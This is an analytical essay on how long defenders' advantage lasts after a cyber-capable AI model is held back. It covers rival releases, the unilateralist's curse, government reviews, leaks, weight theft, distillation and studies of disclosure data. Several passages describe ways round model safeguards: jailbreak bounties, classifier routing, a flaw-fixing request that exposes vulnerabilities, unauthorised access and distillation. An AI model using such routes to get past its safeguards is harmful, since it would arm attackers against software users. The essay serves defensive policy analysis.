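Anthropic controlled how long Mythos Preview stayed private, but not how long defenders kept their advantage, because other companies were building similar models. If several developers can reach a capability, and any of them can release it without the others' consent, the head start ends at the earliest release:

*end of head start = the earliest, among all developers, of (date of reaching the capability + time the developer holds the model back).*

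Suppose company A is the first to build a model with advanced offensive capabilities and holds it back for twelve months. Company B catches up in month 2 and plans to wait six months, until month 8, before releasing its model. Company C catches up only in month 7 but releases its model immediately, which ends the head start. Even if A waited three years, the head start would still end in month 7. Persuading C to wait three months would extend it by only one month, because B would release in month 8.

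Adding developers shortens the expected head start, even if none of them is especially reckless. Suppose each developer's release is equally likely to fall at any time in the next twelve months, independently of the others. The expected wait for the earliest of *N* releases is then 12 / (*N* + 1) months, which is six months with one developer, four with two, three with three and two with five. Real release dates aren't independent, because developers read the same research and watch one another's products. If the dates cluster as a result, each extra developer brings the earliest one forward by less.

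### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a related problem that can arise even when everyone means well. Several people can each take an action that affects everybody, and each will do so only if it seems to do more good than harm. Each judges its value with some error. If the action is harmful, it will still happen if just one person overestimates its value enough, and a larger group is more likely to contain such a person.

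If *p* is the chance that one person mistakes the harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is

*1 − (1 − p)^N.*

In the paper's main example, the true value of the action is −1, and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person wrongly judges the action worthwhile about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people and about 82% with ten.

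The model leaves out the money companies make from a release. Suppose each company values that income at 0.5 on the same scale, and so releases an AI system whenever it expects the harm to be below 0.5. The chance of a harmful release then rises from 16% to 31% with one company, and from 50% to 77% with four.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share information, defer to a joint decision, or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. Under the last approach, each person asks what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful, because one person's choice changes the outcome only in that case. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if they estimate the action's value to be above 1, rather than above 0. National laws can settle a dispute within a country, but the country with the most favorable view of the action will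 then be the one to allow it.

The same paper concedes that much historical progress came from people who defied their peers, a point that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up in reply. Bostrom and colleagues' own answer is that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. The curse also applies only if a release does more harm than good, which is a more basic limit for AI releases. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about that in April 2026, so the model of the curse can't show which was right.

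### Who released what in 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would take six to eighteen months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, sixteen days after the announcement.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 first to paying users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. Software developers could build it into their own products from the next day. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) explains that this kind of access needed different safeguards. Developers paid $5 per million tokens sent to the model and $30 per million it produced, at most a quarter of what Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview.

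The British AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview performed similarly. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, a difference too small to show which model is better. GPT-5.5 did better on a range of shorter security tasks, but Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

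OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 stricter classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests, and warned that some users might find them annoying at first. It also monitored accounts and added protections against repeated misuse. In an example OpenAI published, the ordinary version refused to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw but offered to help check whether a system was affected. The version for verified defenders wrote the exploit but wouldn't try it on a live system. OpenAI rated the model's cyber abilities "High" on its own risk scale, below the top level, "Critical".

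Anthropic itself made Claude Fable 5 generally available on 9 June, 63 days after Project Glasswing began. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5. When its classifiers detect a request about hacking, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic expected its safeguards as a whole to trigger this switch in fewer than 5% of sessions, and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. When testers did not try to evade the classifiers, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive tasks.

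Testers also looked for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. Participants in a public bounty found none in over 1,000 hours of testing, though the British institute made progress towards one in a brief trial.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out how quickly the company went from treating all existing safeguards as insufficient to selling a public version. Anthropic attributed the change to better safeguards. GPT-5.5 had also left Anthropic with less to gain by waiting, whether or not that influenced the decision.

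The Chinese open-weight releases followed in late August and November. Both developers responded to the danger, Z.ai by delaying its release two weeks and Moonshot by filtering its training data.

| Release | Days after Glasswing began | Who could use it | What stood in an attacker's way |
|---|---:|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, 23 April | 16 | Paying users | Classifiers, monitoring and account controls |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 63 | The public, except from 12 June to 1 July | Classifiers that pass risky requests to a weaker model, and monitoring |
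| GLM-5.3, about 28 August | About 143 | Anyone with enough computing power | Built-in refusals that simple techniques often defeat |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November | 211 | Anyone with enough computing power | Filtered training data, which lowered its hacking score only modestly |

Anthropic's forecast of the head start was too long, whether the head start ends when a rival sells a model with broadly similar abilities or when anyone can download a comparable one. The first happened within three weeks and the second in under five months.

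### Safeguards, slower rivals and better-armed defenders

Whether the head start lasted 16 days or 143 depends largely on how much GPT-5.5's safeguards blocked. A company that runs its own model can fix weaknesses in its safeguards. For Fable 5 and other models of its class, Anthropic also keeps a record of all use for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests. Once someone has downloaded GLM-5.3, Z.ai can't fix the safeguards on that copy or record how it is used.

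Test results support this. Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests that one outside tester sent using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. In Anthropic's own tests, simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards. The tests were different, and Anthropic published both results, but the difference is large.

Safeguards work less well where attack and defence look alike. In June the US government became concerned about a way around Fable 5's restrictions. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws in it. The model found a few minor flaws that were already known, and Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 and other public models could do the same. Maintainers make this request every day, but an attacker who gets the repairs also learns where the flaws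 are. A public release can therefore help attackers find flaws even if its safeguards prevent them from building exploits. The case for relying on safeguards is strongest for exploits, where Mythos Preview had its clearest lead.

The length of the head start also depends on how far behind the least cautious developer is. A company that publishes everything immediately doesn't shorten the head start until it has a comparable model to publish. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.5's weights in April, anyone could have downloaded a model with most of Mythos Preview's abilities 16 days into the head start. Because OpenAI and Anthropic both kept their weights private, no such model was available to download until late August. This gave defenders about four more months, but keeping the weights private could not have extended the head start once GLM-5.3 was out.

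The least cautious developer sets an upper limit on the head start, and any developer closer to the front can shorten it. Leaders won't gain more time for the next model by waiting longer, so extending the head start requires slowing the followers or giving defenders access sooner.

A rival's early release also helps defenders. About 50 organisations had Mythos Preview in April. A software company outside that group had no head start until OpenAI's supposedly incautious release of GPT-5.5, which gave it about 127 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out. This benefit depends on the release's safeguards, because if attackers got the same abilities on the same day, defenders would have no time to repair anything first.

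Open weights help some defenders too, including organisations that can't send private code to an outside company. But attackers get the same model at the same time. The 2026 evidence supports this reply much better for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 than for GLM-5.3.

### Rules for one company and requests to all

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. It argued in its revised Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Similar reasoning applies to releases, since a head start lasts only until the first developer releases a model with comparable capabilities.

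Two months later Anthropic held back Mythos Preview on its own. The two decisions are compatible because a company that stops training falls behind, while one that delays a release still has the model and can share it with defenders in the meantime.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks all leading American developers to accept a short review. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The developer of a model that reaches the test's threshold may give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Officials will also ask developers to work with them to choose partners for early access, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Treasury is to set up a voluntary clearinghouse to coordinate the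 search for flaws and the distribution of patches.

Developers can decline all of this. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* says that Trump pulled an earlier version amid concerns about American competitiveness. The final text bars using the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

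Roll Call (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley supported the order but wanted Congress to make reviews compulsory, and that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, called voluntary reviews insufficient. The earliest-release argument supports them on this point, because the developer in the greatest hurry is the one that most needs to wait and the one most likely to decline a voluntary review.

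On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government imposed binding restrictions on only one developer, Anthropic. It used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

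GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, so if Anthropic was right that the model could find the same flaws, the controls did little to keep that ability from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, though the British tests also found the two companies' models close in ability. In April, the White House had similarly urged Anthropic not to broaden access to Mythos Preview, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Axios. GPT-5.5 was either on sale by then or about to be.

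The controls also took Mythos 5 away from defenders, who could still use Anthropic's other models. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies in late June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. When any one party can block an action, the most pessimistic judgement prevails, even if the action would do good.

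Anthropic said afterwards that it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a law set out a fair and transparent process. It promised to let federal authorities test its models before release. It also proposed working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. A common scale would bring the companies closer to judging severity jointly instead of separately, which is one of the remedies Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

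### Would 30 days be enough to harden anything?

The value of the 30-day review depends on who can use the model during it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the 30 days come before the developer first releases the model to trusted partners. The government could use that time to search its own systems for vulnerabilities, but a company that makes hospital software or runs a power grid would not have access yet.

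On that timetable, the review could shorten the head start, because foreign developers keep working during it. Suppose a full 30-day review had delayed the first Glasswing access from 7 April to 7 May, and Z.ai had still published GLM-5.3 in late August. Defenders would have had about 113 days instead of 143. If they had reported a flaw on the first day and a maintainer had fixed it at Anthropic's 135-day deadline, it would have remained unpatched for about three weeks after anyone could download GLM-5.3.

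Thirty days would be more useful if trusted partners could work with the model throughout. They could search a lot of code, fix the most serious flaws and protect users of software that updates itself. But 30 days is less than a quarter of the time Anthropic allows maintainers before it publishes a flaw, and operators of industrial equipment would barely have begun testing the patches. A month is better suited to deciding whether a model is dangerous and who should get it first than to hardening software.

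The Federation of American Scientists also doubts that outsiders could trust those decisions. The head of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The organisation proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that the government's standards institute publish the criteria. These changes would make the review more credible but wouldn't give defenders more time.

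### The September accord and China's draft controls

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of oversight: internal controls on a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of the company's board. The controls should cover cybersecurity risks and keep models from breaking into systems by themselves. A separate order Trump signed that day only told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

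*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no new legal duties, though it leaves open turning the measures into law later.

None of the four layers requires a company to delay a release or to give defenders a model first. Better controls could still affect the timing, because a company that finds a problem may choose to wait. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. It also quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argued that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers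 would reduce the risks.

The accord doesn't include Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek. On the day of the signing, Anthropic published its finding that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, so a developer outside the accord had already made the most important open-weight release. Bostrom and colleagues identified this limit in national rules. The week before, Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he didn't want to cooperate much further because the United States was ahead.

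China's own rules could apply to those developers. In October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or research papers, so GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain available.

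If the final rules required a licence to publish weights abroad, Chinese officials could delay the release of future models, which no American order can do. But the draft simplifies the procedure for open-source exports, and the ministry has said that most AI technology will stay freely exportable.

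## Could a leak, theft or copying end the head start early?

Attackers could gain access to the defenders' model, steal it or copy its abilities without waiting for a rival's release. The damage depends on what they get and whether the developer can take it away.

| Route | What the attacker gains | Can the developer end it after noticing? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use of a hosted model | The model's help for as long as the access lasts | Yes, by cutting off the access |
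| Misuse through the ordinary interface | Answers that the safeguards should have blocked | Yes, by closing accounts and improving the safeguards |
| Distillation, or training another model on this one's answers | A rival model with some of the same abilities | Only in part; the collected answers and the rival model remain |
| Theft of the weights | A private copy of the whole model | No |

Even when a developer can cut an attacker off, the attacker keeps any flaws or exploits the model has already produced.

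### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person familiar with the matter. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up, and guessed where to find the model. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, two weeks after the announcement.

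The known effects were slight. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which also draws on Bloomberg, reports that the group used the model for harmless tasks, not cyberattacks.

CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems and had detected no breach beyond them. Anthropic did not confirm the two weeks of use or the harmless purpose, which rest on Bloomberg's reporting.

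David Lindner, the head of security at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random forum could get in, China already had. He offered no direct evidence for this guess. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted up to August, reports finding no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, though Anthropic can only report what it detected.

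Two weeks is a small part of the 143 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out, but it is long enough to search a lot of code. Stolen access to other models has lasted longer. Anthropic describes criminals who used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks. Anthropic now limits keys in its lowest tier to seven days, which would have ended that access sooner unless the thieves could also get new keys.

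### Misuse by ordinary customers

Once Anthropic released Fable 5, anyone with an account could try to get past its safeguards. According to a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, Amazon told the US government that its researchers might have found a way to do so, and Anthropic said this seemed to have prompted the export controls in June.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that probably no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. Its strategy was to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to develop, and to watch for successful ones so it could shut them down quickly.

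The directive also showed how quickly a developer can withdraw a hosted model. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day.

### Theft of the weights

Someone who steals the weights can switch off the safeguards and run the model where the developer can't monitor it. The usual yardstick for protection against this is a scale that the RAND Corporation published in 2024. It has five levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

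- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops professionals looking for easy targets.
- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders.
- Level 4 stops the standard operations of the world's leading cyber powers.
- Level 5 stops those powers' top-priority operations.

Anthropic tightened security around its model weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Among other measures, it limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, since a thief has to move a very large file. But its standard did not cover attacks by state programmes that specifically targeted the company, which puts it below level 4. That August, the RAND report's lead author, Sella Nevo, proposed a "sprint" toward level 5.

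Level 5 was apparently still a goal in May 2026, when 35 members of the US House of Representatives cited Nevo's proposal in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026). They asked the national cyber director to consider what secure facilities the country would need to run models more capable than Mythos, and to plan for a confirmed or suspected theft of weights. They noted that the forum users had not stolen any weights, but they thought the incident showed how soon a restricted model becomes a target.

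A theft would end the head start against the thief, but not necessarily against anyone else. A foreign intelligence agency would have good reason to keep its copy secret, to protect its advantage and to hide the break-in. The copy would lose value as other models caught up. A thief who took Mythos Preview in early May would have gained nearly four months over waiting for GLM-5.3, while one who took it in mid-August would have gained about two weeks.

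### Distillation

Distillation means training a less capable model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that the method is legitimate and that AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to competitors using fraudulent accounts to distill Claude in breach of its terms.

In February Anthropic attributed the 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June it told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba's AI lab, Qwen, had used almost 25,000 accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September it was attributing more than 151 million exchanges since May to Alibaba, according to the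 American radio station WDEZ. The two Alibaba counts cover some of the same weeks, so they can't be added together.

This is hard to spot partly because a busy programmer could easily produce as many exchanges as the average account in the June figures, about 26 a day over 45 days.

OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI had already accused six companies, including Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

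Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" to protect its monopoly. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China also warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

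These figures count exchanges and tokens. They don't measure how much hacking skill a rival gained, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that they don't even measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI in general. The American agencies list software engineering and mathematics among the skills that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun were after, but they don't list hacking.

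Hacking skill could still spread indirectly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was nearly as good at building exploits when Moonshot filtered material about cyberattacks out of its training data. Unless the filter missed a lot, most of that skill must have come from other abilities, probably including programming, and distillers do collect examples of programming.

Kimi K3 is the best direct clue, and it suggests that copying would not end the head start early. NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train K3, yet K3 completed no exploits on ExploitBench in July. Fable 5's safeguards may be one reason, because a distiller who asked for exploits would have received answers from the weaker Opus 4.8. Moonshot also had little time, since Fable 5 was available for only a few days in June and then again from 1 July.

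The evidence on whether distillation improved GLM-5.3 is less clear. The agencies say that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, shortly before it announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai credited the model's improvement to further training, which could have included that data.

A developer that notices distillation can close the accounts involved, but the distiller keeps the answers it has already collected. The agencies describe operators who switch automatically to another supplier when one blocks them. Martindale says that stopping direct querying may be fairly simple, but that stopping companies from buying other people's conversations with a model is much harder.

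The agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately run at maximum use, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A maintainer who starts scanning a large program may produce the same usage pattern. If the AI developer mistakes the maintainer for a distiller, the maintainer could receive worse answers without knowing it. Verifying defenders' identities in advance would reduce that risk.

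A small early-access programme gives some protection against distillation, since a competitor can't easily send millions of questions to a model that only vetted organisations can use. A public release removes much of that protection, even if its safeguards stop ordinary criminals.

### More partners, more exposure

Each new partner can repair more software, but its staff, contractors and computers also give intruders another way in. Lindner estimated that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos Preview across the first 40 or so companies, and thought a leak became more likely with each addition.

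The April incident is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The forum users came in through systems for vendors who help Anthropic develop its models, according to Citizen Digital's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model*. That route would have existed even if Project Glasswing had had no partners. Meanwhile, the restrictions kept out at least one important defender. Axios reported that CISA lacked access to Mythos on the day of Bloomberg's report, and the House members cite that story.

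The number of partners is also only one part of the exposure. If all partners are equally likely to leak, then

*expected days of unauthorised use = number of partners × chance that each one leaks × days until the developer cuts the intruder off.*

Going from 50 partners to 200 quadruples the exposure, but if the developer also cuts intruders off after three and a half days instead of two weeks, the exposure stays the same. In practice partners differ, and a water company may be easier to break into than Apple or Google. This supports Anthropic's requirement that the 150 organisations it added in June meet its security standards first. A partner that uses a hosted model doesn't need a copy of the weights, so adding such a partner increases the risk of unauthorised use far more than the risk of theft.

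Waiting to add partners reduces the advantage an intruder would gain over other attackers, but it also leaves the new partners less time to fix their software. By August 2026 an intruder would have gained only a few weeks, and a partner that joined then would have had only those weeks to find flaws and get the fixes installed. Speed therefore matters in choosing partners, and one that can ship repairs within a month justifies more risk of a leak or theft than one that needs six months.

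The House members asked for a voluntary framework that would widen early access for vetted defenders and tighten control, with rules for securing vendors' systems and quickly revoking access after misuse.

### Theft or ordinary competition?

In 2026, ordinary competition did far more than the forum leak to end the head start. The leak came on the first day, but it reached only a handful of people and led to no known attacks. GPT-5.5 was on sale after 16 days, and anyone could download GLM-5.3 after about 143 days.

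In the spring, IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reached a similar conclusion without assuming any theft. It used an estimate that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones to infer that they could match Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner.

But some of what looks like competition may be copying. Chen and Zhang report that Anthropic, in its letter to the senators, argued that distillation helps China reach Mythos Preview's abilities faster. If distillation saved Z.ai two months (an invented figure), the head start would have lasted about 204 days without it. Users would then have had 69 days instead of 8 to install the patch for a flaw reported on the first day and fixed at Anthropic's 135-day deadline. So distillation could greatly reduce the time users have to install patches without being the event that visibly ends a head start.

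Theft of the weights is the hardest of these threats to judge, because a successful thief would probably keep quiet. A company worried about ordinary criminals is much more likely to lose its head start to a rival AI developer's release than to theft. A ministry worried about a foreign intelligence service can't be sure it ever had a head start.

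## What did early access change in its first seven months?

Two November 2026 studies of Project Glasswing reached seemingly contradictory results, but both can be right because they looked at different groups repairing software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) looked mainly at large companies repairing their own products. It found that organisations with early access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed and still fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, looked at flaws Anthropic had found in open-source software, which other people, often volunteers, have to repair. It counted only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public record.

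### Organisations with the model and companies without it

Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, counted the vulnerabilities that 13 organisations published each month: Anthropic, its eleven launch partners, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese companies, from Huawei to small router makers. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese-controlled companies from all its models, so none of them could have joined later. The counts cover October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch. Mosk subtracted the growth in the Chinese companies' counts from the growth in the Glasswing members' counts. The difference is the effect of access if the two groups' counts would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

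Relative to the Chinese companies, the members' disclosures rose by about 120%, or roughly 36 vulnerabilities a month for each member on top of the usual 29. High-impact vulnerabilities, those that could do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%. Memory errors roughly doubled, as did flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check. The average member's own security team went from about 4 credited discoveries a month to 32.

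The result held up in several checks. When Mosk moved the launch date back a year in the analysis, the effect disappeared. The estimate stayed at about 100% or higher no matter which single member was left out. Adding nine Russian companies, which Anthropic also bars, made no difference because they had published only ten vulnerabilities in total.

### How much of the rise came from Mythos Preview?

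Chinese companies are an imperfect comparison group, partly because they must report flaws to a ministry within two days and may not share the details with most foreign organisations. Chinese disclosures rose from 157 to 193 a month, whereas a tightening of these rules in April would have reduced them and made Glasswing look more effective than it was. Mosk also found no sign that disclosures had moved to channels outside the companies' control. Most of the 267 companies are tiny and publish less than one vulnerability a month. The estimated increase is about 90% when the comparison group includes only the 27 best-known companies.

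A harder problem is that the Chinese companies also lacked other American models. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February and GPT-5.5 in April, and some Glasswing partners also had early access from OpenAI. When Mosk allowed for a separate jump in February, the effect from April onwards fell from about 120% to about 63%, and another 57% dated from February. Even this split is imprecise, because the launch partners already had Mythos Preview in March.

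Outside researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, but the number of flaws they reported in members' products also tripled, from about 18 to 54 a month per member. This increase accounts for around two-fifths of the total rise, more than the members' own teams contributed. Something besides early access was therefore raising the numbers, most likely public AI tools.

Mosk also compared the members with 26 large companies outside China, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel, which could use the public American models. Measured against these companies, the increase was only about 40%, with more statistical uncertainty. This comparison had to stop in May, before Anthropic expanded the programme, and the members' lead over the Chinese companies was also smaller in those first two months than it became later. At least one of the 26 also had early access. Anthropic gave the model to more than 40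 unnamed organisations in April, and it cites Cloudflare's findings as an example of its partners' results.

Early access therefore probably increased disclosures, but Mythos Preview's own contribution may be closer to 50% than to 120%. The 120% figure is better read as the combined effect of American AI models on some of the world's best-staffed software companies.

Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found at least one flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on members' products reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch than researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' products. The tripling of outside reports came mostly from newcomers. If the members' AI searches drove these established researchers elsewhere, companies without access gained some scrutiny. The effect is small, equivalent to a typical researcher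 in this group reporting about one fewer flaw in members' products every two years, and part of it may come from a shift that began before the launch.

### Disclosures, repairs and attacks

The number of published CVEs is an imperfect measure of how many flaws companies found or fixed. Companies usually publish a CVE when the fix is ready, so a rise in CVEs generally means more fixes. But a company could also raise its count by publishing old flaws it had withheld. Mosk found little sign of this. The increase came from flaws that companies published within three months of reserving a CVE number, while the number of older ones didn't change.

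CVE counts can also leave out repairs. By late May, Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, according to Anthropic. In Mosk's data, Cloudflare published no CVEs in April or May and about one a month after that, probably because a company can repair a service it runs itself without asking customers to install anything, so it has less need to announce the flaw. JPMorganChase, a launch partner, published none in the whole period.

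Mosk measured repair speed using 658 flaws reported between October 2025 and June 2026 by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' discoveries to software makers. Members did not become slower at fixing flaws relative to other companies, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, also passed on fixes as fast as before.

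However, the Zero Day Initiative publishes a flaw only after the company has fixed it. A company with a growing backlog of untouched reports would still look fast in these data if it quickly fixed the ones it got to. Mosk acknowledges this and suspects such a backlog exists, because Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month, while the members' extra disclosures came to only about 470 a month.

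The share of members' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, relative to the Chinese companies. It fell because members published more vulnerabilities, while the number exploited didn't change. Before the launch, members published about 340 vulnerabilities a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them (1.9%) within three months. In April and May, members published about 670 a month, and attackers still exploited about 6.5 (1.0%).

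Mosk calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established", and the comparison with China is particularly weak. Security firms typically detect attacks on Chinese products about six months after disclosure, but detect attacks on members' products the same day, so only eight Chinese vulnerabilities in the study counted as exploited within three months. The comparison with the 26 other companies avoids that problem. It shows no significant fall in the share exploited within one month of disclosure, but a fall of about two-thirds in the share exploited within three months.

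The unchanged number is still mildly good news, because twice as many disclosures could have led to twice as many attacks. The data rule out a doubling, but not a moderate change in either direction. They also can't yet show that defenders found flaws before attackers would have. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used that summer. The follow-up for the comparison with the 26 companies also ended in late August, just as GLM-5.3's weights came out, so it covers a period when few attackers could have had a comparable model.

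### What Anthropic's ledger covers

Anthropic publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Both cover flaws that Anthropic (2026) found by scanning open-source software with Claude models. If Microsoft uses Mythos Preview to find and fix a flaw in Windows, the flaw appears in neither. The ledger is therefore a poor measure of Project Glasswing as a whole, but it is useful for tracking what happens to flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's code.

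| Stage on 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---:|
| Candidates, before any check | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic sent to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |
| Ledger marks as fixed | 217 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before triage, so the 37,966 candidates are not all vulnerabilities. Dividing 217 fixes by that number gives 0.6%, which far understates how effective maintainers were, because most candidates never reached them. Maintainers had patched at least 12% of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic did send.

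The ledger also lags behind the dashboard. VulnCheck reports that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November. In those eight weeks, the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208, from 421 in September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) to 629 in November. Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who wrote both analyses, had noticed the mismatch and suspected careless, partly automated record-keeping. The mismatch may also arise because Anthropic waits about 45 days after a patch before it publishes a flaw's details, so recent repairs may not yet appear as fixed. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, which adds to the delay.

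About 1,650 ledger entries are marked as duplicates, meaning that they describe the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck also cites these entries as evidence that other people are finding flaws Anthropic has yet to report, but they don't show that. Better evidence for VulnCheck's concern is Garrity's finding that maintainers had patched 18 flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them.

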